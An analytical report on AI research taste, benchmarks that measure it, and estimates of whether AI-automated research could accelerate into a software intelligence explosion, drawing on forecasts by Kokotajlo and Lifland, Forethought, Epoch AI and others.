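Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured on a small scale how much computing good judgement can save. Their research agent improves machine-learning programs by repeatedly rewriting the best one so far. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidates, a language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. Across 20 tasks, it needed about 15 hours to reach the score it would otherwise have reached in 24. The same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and judged the candidates,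 so a stronger model can't explain the gain.

The average score was 0.684 without a judge, 0.711 with a judge that only read the candidates, and 0.729 with one that could also run small pilot experiments. To measure the most a judge could add, Foster and colleagues ran every candidate and kept the best, without counting the extra time against the agent. This gave 0.748, so the better judge had achieved about 70% of the possible gain. This design only tests how well a judge picks from a given list, though, and research taste also includes thinking of good experiments to try.

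### The survey behind the estimates

The early estimates of what taste is worth depend heavily on a survey of eight people, which Kokotajlo and Lifland conducted among friends between November 2024 and March 2025. The survey produced the figure of 6.25 for a company staffed only by its best researchers, and they had guessed 4 before they saw the answers. The respondents estimated a 3.25-fold gain from better taste alone.

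If the separate gains multiply, that leaves a factor of only about 1.9 for engineering and everything else. The respondents therefore thought the best researchers stand out more for their judgement than for their coding.

Eight answers are enough to show that some people who have seen the work up close think differences in judgement are large, but not to distinguish a spread of 2 from a spread of 5. The respondents were friends of the forecasters and may share their outlook, and none has worked at a company made up only of its best researchers. They also judge their colleagues' taste mainly by results, which depend partly on luck. A researcher whose first project happens to succeed will probably get more computing power for the next one, and may then appear to have better taste than an equally good colleague.

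Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite the very high pay of top researchers at AI companies. This pay suggests that companies see large differences between researchers, but it is a poor guide to the size of those differences, since a company may also pay to keep someone away from a competitor.

### From 25 to 250 to 2,000

Squaring the 3.25 gives about 10.6, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded to a tenfold lead for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) over the best human. They multiplied this by 25, the software uplift for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), to get an uplift of 250 for a SIAR.

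They used a spread in taste of 3.25 instead of 6.25 because they expected engineering to matter much less by then. A spread of 2 would have given an uplift of 100, a spread of 5 an uplift of 625, and a spread of 6.25 an uplift of almost 1,000.

The calculation also assumes that ten times the taste means ten times the progress. The survey question was about the speed of research, which fits that assumption. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe a researcher with ten times the taste as one who needs a tenth of the experimental resources for the same progress. On that description, ten times the taste has the same effect as ten times the experiment compute. Respondents to their polls thought that much extra compute would make research at most about twice as fast, and Greenblatt's formula from the previous section gives a factor of 2.8. With 2.8 in place of 10, a SIAR's uplift would be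 about 70.

There are two reasons to think the true factor is closer to 10. First, better choices also save time. A researcher who finds the answer in 3 experiments instead of 30 avoids waiting for the other 27, and extra chips can't remove that wait if each experiment depends on the result of the last. Second, labour would be extremely plentiful by this stage. If labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other, as in the CES formula with a negative ρ, ten times the compute would then give nearly ten times the progress. The figure of 250 is therefore most plausible if compute is a tight bottleneck, although the same bottleneck would make the SAR's uplift of 25 harder to reach.

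The estimate for the step from a SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is rougher. Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the step in units of the jump from SAR to SIAR, each worth a factor of 10. They thought reaching the ASI standard in AI research would take a bit less than one such jump, and extending it to every other cognitive task would take about half a jump more. They put the total at 1.25 jumps, which gives a factor of 10^1.25, or about 18, and an uplift of about 4,400. They then reduced the factor to 8 because they expected returns to research effort to fall, which brought the uplift to 2,000. They gave no calculation for the reduction.

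The extra half jump also needs explaining, because being good at law or medicine does not obviously speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the half jump as a further rise in general ability, which would also improve research. If an AI instead reached the ASI standard by learning other professions one at a time, its research might barely speed up.

They are very uncertain about the number of jumps. When they forecast how long the step would take, they used a median of 1.5 jumps and an 80% interval from 0.3 to 7.5. Without a reduction for falling returns, the ends of that interval would correspond to uplifts of 500 and about 8 billion. The figure of 2,000 is best read as "several times more than a SIAR".

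### Taste in standard deviations

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model replaced these jumps with a continuous curve. It gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, a taste of 3.7. Taste grows exponentially along this scale, so that for a researcher *z* standard deviations above the median,

taste = 3.7^(*z*/3.1)

Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

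| Standard deviations above the median | Taste, in median researchers | How rare among humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Half are better |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1 in 44 |
| 3.1 | 3.7 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6.2 | 14 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 9.3 | 51 | SIAR level; no human would be expected to reach it |

A SIAR at a company with 1,000 researchers is at 9.3 standard deviations, where taste is 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50 times the median. That makes it worth about 14 times as much as the best researcher, compared with 10 times in the April 2025 forecast.

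The model also calculates how much an AI's taste would raise the average taste of a whole company. In the model, the AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the average is taken across all positions, including those the AI fills. An AI with median taste would replace the lower half of the staff but raise the average by only about 12%, since the people it replaced were not much worse. An AI as good as the best human would replace everyone and raise the average to about 3.4 times its original level. Most of the benefit therefore comes after AI passes the median researcher. Whether these gains then compound depends on how fast taste improves compared with how fast ideas get harder to find.

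One critic who had discussed the model with its developers published two doubts about it. The critic had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good. The critic also thought a simple average undervalues the best people, because they set the direction for everyone else.

The developers replied that exponential growth is only an approximation near the human range, because their full model includes a limit on taste that slows growth higher up. They also used survey answers from 12 people to compare two parts of the human range. If growth there is exponential, taste should rise by the same factor per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The ratio between the two was 1.01 if respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind, close to the predicted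 1. The developers advised taking this "with a huge grain of salt". They accepted the point about averages and said they had meant to change the method but had not got to it.

The survey answers support the rule only up to about 3 standard deviations, and a SIAR is beyond 9. A curve that flattened at 4 would fit the answers just as well. The answers are also opinions about people, but the rule applies them to AI systems that may be much better than any human at predicting results and much worse at noticing badly posed questions.

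### Tests based on what humans prefer or publish

By late 2025, researchers had begun to test AI judgement directly. TastyBench, published that December, started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. It ranked these papers by how quickly they had gathered citations over 15 months, then tested whether AI models could tell from the core ideas of two papers which would do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped.

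No humans took the test, so its creators concluded only that the models did not have superhuman taste. Citations also depend on fame, timing and fashion, and a short summary of an idea may leave out the detail that made it work.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used expert opinion instead. Working through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other. An AI model gets a pair right if it picks the proposal that the researcher preferred.

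Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, narrowly above the 50% expected from guessing. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were all near chance. Each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is too large to rank the models reliably. Baig and colleagues estimated that other human researchers would agree on 77% of the pairs. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more time to reason, but most other models did not benefit.

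Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Random guessing would get about half of those right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on such pairs rose by 17 percentage points. At least part of the gap to humans may therefore come from a correctable bias.

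The human figure has weaknesses too. Before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair on only 53% of comparisons between proposals for the same question, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, and rose further when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals with a large difference in score. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the humans could talk to each other and the models could not. One of the test's creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader calculated that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

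Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared AI research proposals as a group with what human researchers later published. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and measured how well these matched papers from 2026. The human level was how well the 2026 papers matched each other. The AI proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They often identified the same problems as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approach. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

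A poor match might mean only that the AI had found something humans had missed. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without telling them which were which. The AI proposals that matched no human paper received the worst reviews, which suggests that most were weak rather than good ideas that humans had missed. But the six models included cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may be weak evidence about the best systems.

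### Tests based on results

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared the research judgement of AI models and humans at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour that delayed the work. Anthropic found these moments, which are far from typical, by searching its researchers' working sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. It showed models each session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. These results are the source of the widely repeated finding that AI models now choose better research directions than humans in at least half of cases.

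Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, so a model could do well without having better judgement overall. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the human's next step was already strong, and reports in a footnote that the models won only about 20% of the time. If that figure applies to Mythos Preview, over two thirds of human decisions would have to be as poor as the selected ones for its suggestions to beat the human choice more than half the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models faced the same moments, but it shows progress between models rather than an advantage over people.

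Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested whether AI agents can tell which of their own ideas are best. Six frontier models each read recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them. A separate AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. But it beat the experiment the agent had written down first by only 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15.

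The proposals were better than the rankings. The auditors and separate AI judges of novelty considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new, and AI reviewers found that 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Because AI models made every judgement, the results don't show how human researchers would compare.

*TasteVal* is the most direct test of taste as the forecasts use the term. The AI under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt at one of the eight research problems gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. If a human expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and the AI reaches it in 20, the AI has twice the expert's taste. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two on each problem, and the comparison uses the best human attempt.

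Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. If the human baseline had median taste, a score of 2.3 would put Opus 5.5 about two standard deviations above the median on the December 2025 scale, still below the best of 1,000 researchers. Opus 5.5 could rank higher than this because the baseline is the best of several specialists.

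AI performance measured by the score at the end of the 40 hours has improved more slowly, doubling only every 14.6 months with no acceleration. Recent models reach a good result much faster than earlier ones, but their ability to go beyond it hasn't improved as much. Both abilities matter for the higher tiers. An AI could qualify as a SIAR by needing far fewer experiments, but discoveries that humans could never make would show up in the final score.

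The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. An AI reviewer classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. It found none in the human submissions either, so this may reflect the tasks and the time limit as much as any lack of originality in the models.

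### Why the tests disagree

*TASTE* and *TasteVal* measure different things. Differences between generations of models can't explain why their results disagree, because the same model, Claude Opus 5, was near chance on *TASTE* but roughly matched the best human attempts on *TasteVal*.

In *TasteVal*, the researcher gets a fixed problem and a clear score, and can correct a bad choice after the next experiment. *TASTE* asks the model for a single judgement about a whole project, without ever showing it how the project turns out, so skill at one task may not carry over to the other. P-Zero Research, which created *TasteVal*, checked how much a clear score helps by hiding the scoring method on four of its tasks. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had seen the scores. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, but Opus 4.5's efficiency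 fell by a similar proportion. Much research at a leading company has no clear score, so the headline figure of 2.3 probably overstates how well AI would choose experiments there.

The results also depend on what a test counts as a right answer. Opinions formed before an experiment can be wrong. Kanke cites an earlier comparison in which experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out. On *TASTE*, an AI with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. *IdeaTaste* has the same problem, since an AI would score badly for excellent ideas that nobody published in 2026. Such tests can show that an AI is worse than human researchers, but they can't measure how much better it is.

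Tests based on results can do that, but so far only for problems that someone else has chosen. To score the choice of problem the same way, a company would have to pursue the directions it rejected as well as the one it picked, perhaps for months, and compare the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland's respondents presumably had such choices in mind when they said the best researchers' taste was worth 3.25 times the median.

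## Whether each gain in research ability speeds up the next

If the value of an AI company's automated researchers doubles, the company has twice the research capacity, so it should reach the next doubling sooner. But the next doubling also takes more work, because the company has already made the easiest improvements. Whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI does all the research depends on which effect is stronger.

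The second effect is familiar to economists, who say that ideas get harder to find. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that steady growth takes an ever larger research effort. The first effect is much less common. Better AI software adds to the supply of AI researchers, whereas a better variety of wheat doesn't lead to more plant breeders.

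### The returns to research effort

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate how the two effects compete with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing power that each AI researcher needs. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

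Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5. The researchers need one and a half months for the second doubling and just over one month for the third. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows if it takes more.

Forecasters express this with a number called *r*, the number of doublings in software gained from each doubling of cumulative research effort. Let *E* be all the research effort so far and *S* the level of the software, with both equal to 1 at the start. Then

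S = E^r, which means E = S^(1/r)

To double *S*, the company has to multiply *E* by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling *S* also doubles the effort the company puts in per day. Dividing the extra work by the extra capacity gives the length of one doubling relative to the last, known as the doubling ratio *b*:

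b = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is 1, *b* is also 1, and every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is above 1, *b* is below 1 and growth accelerates. If *r* is below 1, growth slows. In the toy example, *r* is 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

Eth and Davidson also apply the formula from a point soon after full automation, assuming the first doubling of software takes a month. With an *r* of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With an *r* of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even when each doubling takes longer than the last, software improves about 30-fold in the first 300 days. Forethought thinks this is perhaps similar to what leading AI systems now gain in a year from software and hardware together.

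With an *r* of 3, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 81 days. Nobody expects that to happen, partly because computing has physical limits. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, gives another reason. The formula treats improvement as continuous, but a real feedback loop runs in rounds. An AI system finds a better training method, the company trains a new model with it, and the new model starts work. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Capability then stays finite however much each round adds, though it could still grow faster than exponentially.

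The length of each round of improvement matters long before progress approaches infinity. Training a leading model can take months, so software efficiency could double every five days only if training became much shorter or if most improvements needed no retraining. Eth and Davidson point out that a company could use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could cut each training run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective compute into it. Ord expects these time savings to reach a limit, which would end the most explosive phase early.

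### How many years of human work each tier would take

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same idea in April 2025 to estimate the distance between their tiers in human-only years. These are the years a human staff of fixed size would need to get from one tier to the next without AI help or more computing power.

They started by guessing that it would take about 10 human-only years in total to reach an automated researcher as good as the company's median one, and about 5 more to reach a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which matches the best human. The second guess came mostly from their estimate for the gap between a superhuman coder and a SAR, which was about two years if the coder only needed new training environments, and about five if the missing skills also needed much more computing power or new science.

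Going from 10 years to 15 multiplies cumulative effort by 1.5. On the logarithmic scale that defines the tiers, the next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), is twice as long. If *r* stays constant, equal distances on that scale take equal multiples of effort, so the company has to multiply its effort by 1.5 twice more:

15 × (15/10)² − 15 = 18.75, or about 19 further years

If the step from the median researcher to a SAR took 10 years instead of 5, the total at that point would be 20 years and the multiple would be 2. The next step would then take 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years.

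The gap in ability between human researchers does not affect this calculation. A larger gap makes a SIAR better, but it also means the first five years produced more improvement, and the two effects cancel out.

The published median is 19 years, with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about the 5-year input, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland used an interval from 1 to 25 years. The formula gives 2.3 and 394 years for those two values. They held the other input fixed at 10 years "for simplicity", although they describe that figure as a quick estimate. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch put the step at 11.5 years, with a range from 1.75 to 27, so they considered the very long outcomes much less likely.

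The median inputs give an estimate of about 80 years for the step from a SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The full simulation gives a median of 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, but they find it conceivable that software progress with fixed computing power would slow dramatically before ASI.

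The forecast converts human-only years to calendar time by dividing them by the software uplift. As the uplift rises from 25 to 250 between a SAR and a SIAR, 19 years of work take about 0.3 years. As it rises from 250 to 2,000 between a SIAR and ASI, 95 years of work take 0.16 years. The second step therefore needs five times as much work but only about half as much time.

This acceleration depends heavily on the figure of 250. If better research taste only saved computing power, a SIAR's uplift might be about 70, as calculated in the previous section. If the uplift for ASI were still eight times that, the first step would take almost six months and the second about seven, so the acceleration would disappear.

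Kokotajlo and Lifland also calculated what their guesses imply for *r*. A 1.5-fold increase in effort is about 0.6 doublings. They assumed the improvement from the median researcher to the best is roughly fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, so *r* is about 4. With 10 years instead of 5, the same improvement takes one doubling of effort, and *r* falls to 2.3. The AI Futures Project later reported that the forecast had in effect used *r* values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points. All four are well above 1.

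### The taste-only test

With its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project considers a narrower case, in which AI already does all the research and its research taste keeps improving, but the company gets no more chips and no better coding. If each doubling of software uplift still takes less time than the last, the group calls this a "taste-only singularity".

The answer depends on three inputs:

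- how much more the best human researchers learn from each experiment than median ones do
- how quickly AI research taste improves as effective compute grows
- how much more research effort each further gain in software efficiency takes

The first two determine how much a better model adds to research, and the third determines how much harder the next improvement is. If research output grows faster than the difficulty, *b* is below 1 and the loop accelerates.

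With the median inputs, *b* is about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, which is equivalent to an *r* of about 0.79. The median *b* in the April forecast was roughly 0.7, so in eight months the group's typical expectation for taste alone had changed from clear acceleration to a gradual slowdown. The group is very uncertain, however. In its simulations, *b* was below 1 in 38% of runs and below 0.7 in 17%.

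According to the AI Futures Project, most of the change comes from the second input. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses about human-only years only implied a rate of improvement in taste. In December, the group estimated that rate from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various past measures. This method is better, but those measures may be a poor guide to taste.

Later evidence might raise the estimate. In *TasteVal*, the best models' research efficiency has grown much faster since December 2025, although their final scores have not. However, the forecasting model's second input is the improvement in taste per increase in effective compute, not per month. If effective compute also grew faster in 2026, that input may have changed much less than the trend over time suggests.

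The 38% is also not the group's probability of a fast transition to superintelligence, because the full model adds new chips and better coding, which can produce rapid progress even when *b* is above 1. Early automation and fast feedback also tend to occur together in the model. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a *b* below the April median, about twice the share among all simulations.

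### Estimates from past software progress

Researchers can estimate *r* from history by dividing the rate at which software improved by the rate at which research effort grew. Eth and Davidson cite a study of computer algorithms in general that found a median efficiency gain of 28% a year for problems with large datasets. Employment and degrees in computing, a rough measure of effort, grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of about 4.

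Epoch AI's estimates for specific fields, which Eth and Davidson collected, are mostly lower:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (logic puzzles) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields. The estimate of *r* for that field ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even their best historical evidence doesn't establish that *r* was above 1.

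Forethought then considered that *r* might be up to twice as high after counting improvements made after a model's initial training, and perhaps twice as high again after counting new capabilities. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But researchers made the historical gains while their supply of computing power was growing rapidly, so Forethought lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. The size of that reduction is a judgement. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how easily labour replaces computing power conflict, so they don't settle it.

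Davidson's best guess for *r* at the time of full automation has also fallen, from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 by April 2025. The later figure comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland, who were describing work that Davidson had not yet published. They report that the same work gave a 50% chance that full automation would compress three years of normal AI progress into one.

The table compares the main estimates. The last column shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a month and *b* stayed constant.

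| Estimate | *r* | *b* | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 5-year case | 4 | 0.59 | 2.5 months |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 10-year case | 2.3 | 0.68 | 3 months |
| Davidson, 2022 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| Davidson, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025, taste only | 0.79 | 1.2 | 26 months |
| Forethought, fixed chips, low end | 0.5 | 2 | 85 years |

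Estimates of *r* above 1 differ little in their consequences. Raising *r* from 2 to 4 changes the total time by less than a month, while raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 changes it by decades. The comparison is rough because the estimates don't all measure the same thing. Forethought's *r* concerns the total thinking that a stock of chips can support, while the December model concerns research uplift.

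*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models how fast and how far progress would go, not just whether *r* is above 1. The AI Futures Project says this work relies mainly on efficiency trends and measures every gain in additional parallel workers. The group considers research taste a more natural unit.

### Efficiency or capability

People disagree about *r* partly because they measure software progress differently. What Kokotajlo and Lifland call measuring "down" means estimating how much less computing power a 2025 algorithm needs to match an AI system from 2015. Measuring "up" means estimating how much more computing power a 2015 algorithm would need to match a system from 2025.

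The two methods disagree because some new algorithms save a much larger proportion of computing power in large models than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main phase of training become 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the scale of leading models. Over ten years, those rates would compound to gains of about 60-fold and 9,500-fold. For the same research effort, the faster rate implies an *r* more than twice as high.

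Most historical estimates measure how much less computing power a modern system needs to reach an old level of performance. Measuring how much more an old algorithm would need to match a modern system is harder, because the test often takes more computing power than researchers have. Davidson doubles *r* to allow for this. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that is too little, because old methods might never reach some new abilities with any amount of computing power, which would make the improvement infinite when measured the second way.

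Measuring down does miss much of what makes new AI systems useful. But algorithms that help most at large scale are also a reason to expect less progress on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough computing power to exploit them. Past progress would then look very fast when measured up, but further progress would stop soon after computing power stopped growing. We therefore can't assume that a high *r* from a period of rapid growth in chips would hold during a software intelligence explosion.

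Whether progress seems to accelerate can also depend on the unit used to measure capability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. For the feedback loop, the useful unit is how much faster research goes, because that determines when the next improvement arrives.

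### Whether the loop is strong enough today

An *r* above 1 is not enough to make progress accelerate. Forethought puts the historical *r* for computer hardware at about 7, yet faster chips did not cause an explosion, because people still had to design the next ones. The earlier algebra applies when AI does all the research, so that doubling the software doubles research effort. While humans still do part of the research, better software adds less to that effort.

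Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, allow for this by multiplying three quantities:

r × (growth in research effort per gain in capability) × (gain in capability per growth in software) > 1

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in human staff or computing power. They set *r* to 1 because software efficiency and the main research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling effective compute raises that score by about 4.5 points. With an *r* of 1, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort to meet the condition, or increase it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

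The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all, but in a later survey Anthropic's technical staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely an overestimate, and even a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only 9% per point. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, although it was probably getting stronger.

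That conclusion depends on the value of *r*, and published estimates of software progress vary widely. The next table applies the same formula to several estimates they cite, assuming that research inputs triple every year.

| Yearly improvement in software | *r* | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3 times (initial training) | 1 | 15% |
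| 3.5 times (all methods) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all methods) | 2.1 | 7% |

At ten times a year, 9% per point would already be enough. But research inputs may be growing much faster than they used to, which would lower *r* unless software progress has sped up to match. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

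A loop can also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power that process needs, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI will probably help more with parts of the work where it can check the results with few resources.

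### The sceptics' case

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI expected most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work, not research. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer three of their arguments.

The first is that research and development has historically explained only about 20% of growth in labour productivity, while most of the rest has come from giving workers more equipment. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of AI's value may eventually come from uses other than research. That is compatible with an explosion, since a short burst of automated research could produce very capable systems before companies apply them to other work.

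Erdil and Barnett also argued that AI research needs so many different skills that AI might automate it after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that companies have a strong incentive to automate their own research first, have plenty of data from it, and can do nearly all of it on computers. AI companies have since automated coding much further than most other jobs, which favours the reply, at least for that part of research.

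Their third argument is the most important for the feedback loop. They thought *r* was probably near or below 1 after allowing for experiments and data, and would soon fall even if it started higher. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that their own estimates of *r* were higher. That reply is weaker now, because the median in their group's December 2025 model corresponds to an *r* below 1 for taste alone.

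In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer and novelist Naam (2026) uses the economists' model to argue that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is much more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues' own figures, since raising the gain per point from 9% to the 15% threshold takes less than a doubling. But they deliberately used a productivity gain they thought was too high. If Naam's estimate uses the same threshold, it implies a gain of only 1.5% to 3% per point. Research effort would then have risen by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points.

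Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Some people who expect much faster progress accept part of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defends a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that models are less productive because of gaps in their basic ability to learn.

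Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but in November METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Outsiders can't fully check the assessment because Anthropic, which commissioned it, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

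If METR is right, Naam was wrong that progress had not accelerated, but he could still be right that the loop is too weak, because AI help can double the pace of progress once without making the next doubling any easier. From the doubled pace, Cotra estimates a software uplift of 2.5 to 3 times. If research effort rose by the same factor over 16 points, the average gain was 6% to 7% per point. The loop would then need to be a little over twice as strong, far less than Naam's figure of 5 to 10 times.

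That average could hide a recent rise. If research effort had doubled over just the last four points, each of those points would have added 19%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the gain directly with a randomised trial, in which a company would give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much each group achieves.

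## Where the improvement might stop

A feedback loop can speed up AI research for a while, but not forever. Toner and colleagues found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau as AI does more of the research. The question is also easy to confuse, because the improvement could run into three different ceilings:

- the most that any researcher, human or AI, could learn from each experiment (research skill)
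- the most that AI could speed up software progress, compared with humans working without it (software uplift)
- the most capable AI that any software could produce on a fixed stock of chips

A company could reach one of these limits while still far from the others. Suppose the best possible AI researcher were 1,000 times as good as the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments. If uplift rises in proportion to skill, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, the uplift of 25 from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would grow to 25,000. If the only benefit of better choices is saving computing power, the factor of 1,000 becomes about 22 under Greenblatt's formula, and the uplift would reach only about 560.

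Uplift doesn't determine how capable the AI finally becomes. Suppose human researchers triple software efficiency every year, and efficiency can improve 10,000-fold before it reaches a limit. Humans would need 8.4 years to reach that limit. With an uplift of 2,000, AI would reach the same limit in a day and a half, and with an uplift of a million in about four minutes, if experiments could run that fast.

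### The case for a high ceiling on research skill

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at selecting experiments, before counting any gain from faster coding. If the best researcher is worth 3.25 median ones, a factor of 1,000 equals almost six gaps of that size, each multiplying ability by 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is only two such gaps above the best human.

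In their scenario, software uplift reaches a million by 2035, meaning AI does in one year what would take humans a million years. They write that they are "very uncertain about how high (or low) the plateau will be". They put little effort into the estimate because the scenario would be much the same if uplift stopped at 1,000, though their best guess is that it would eventually rise much higher.

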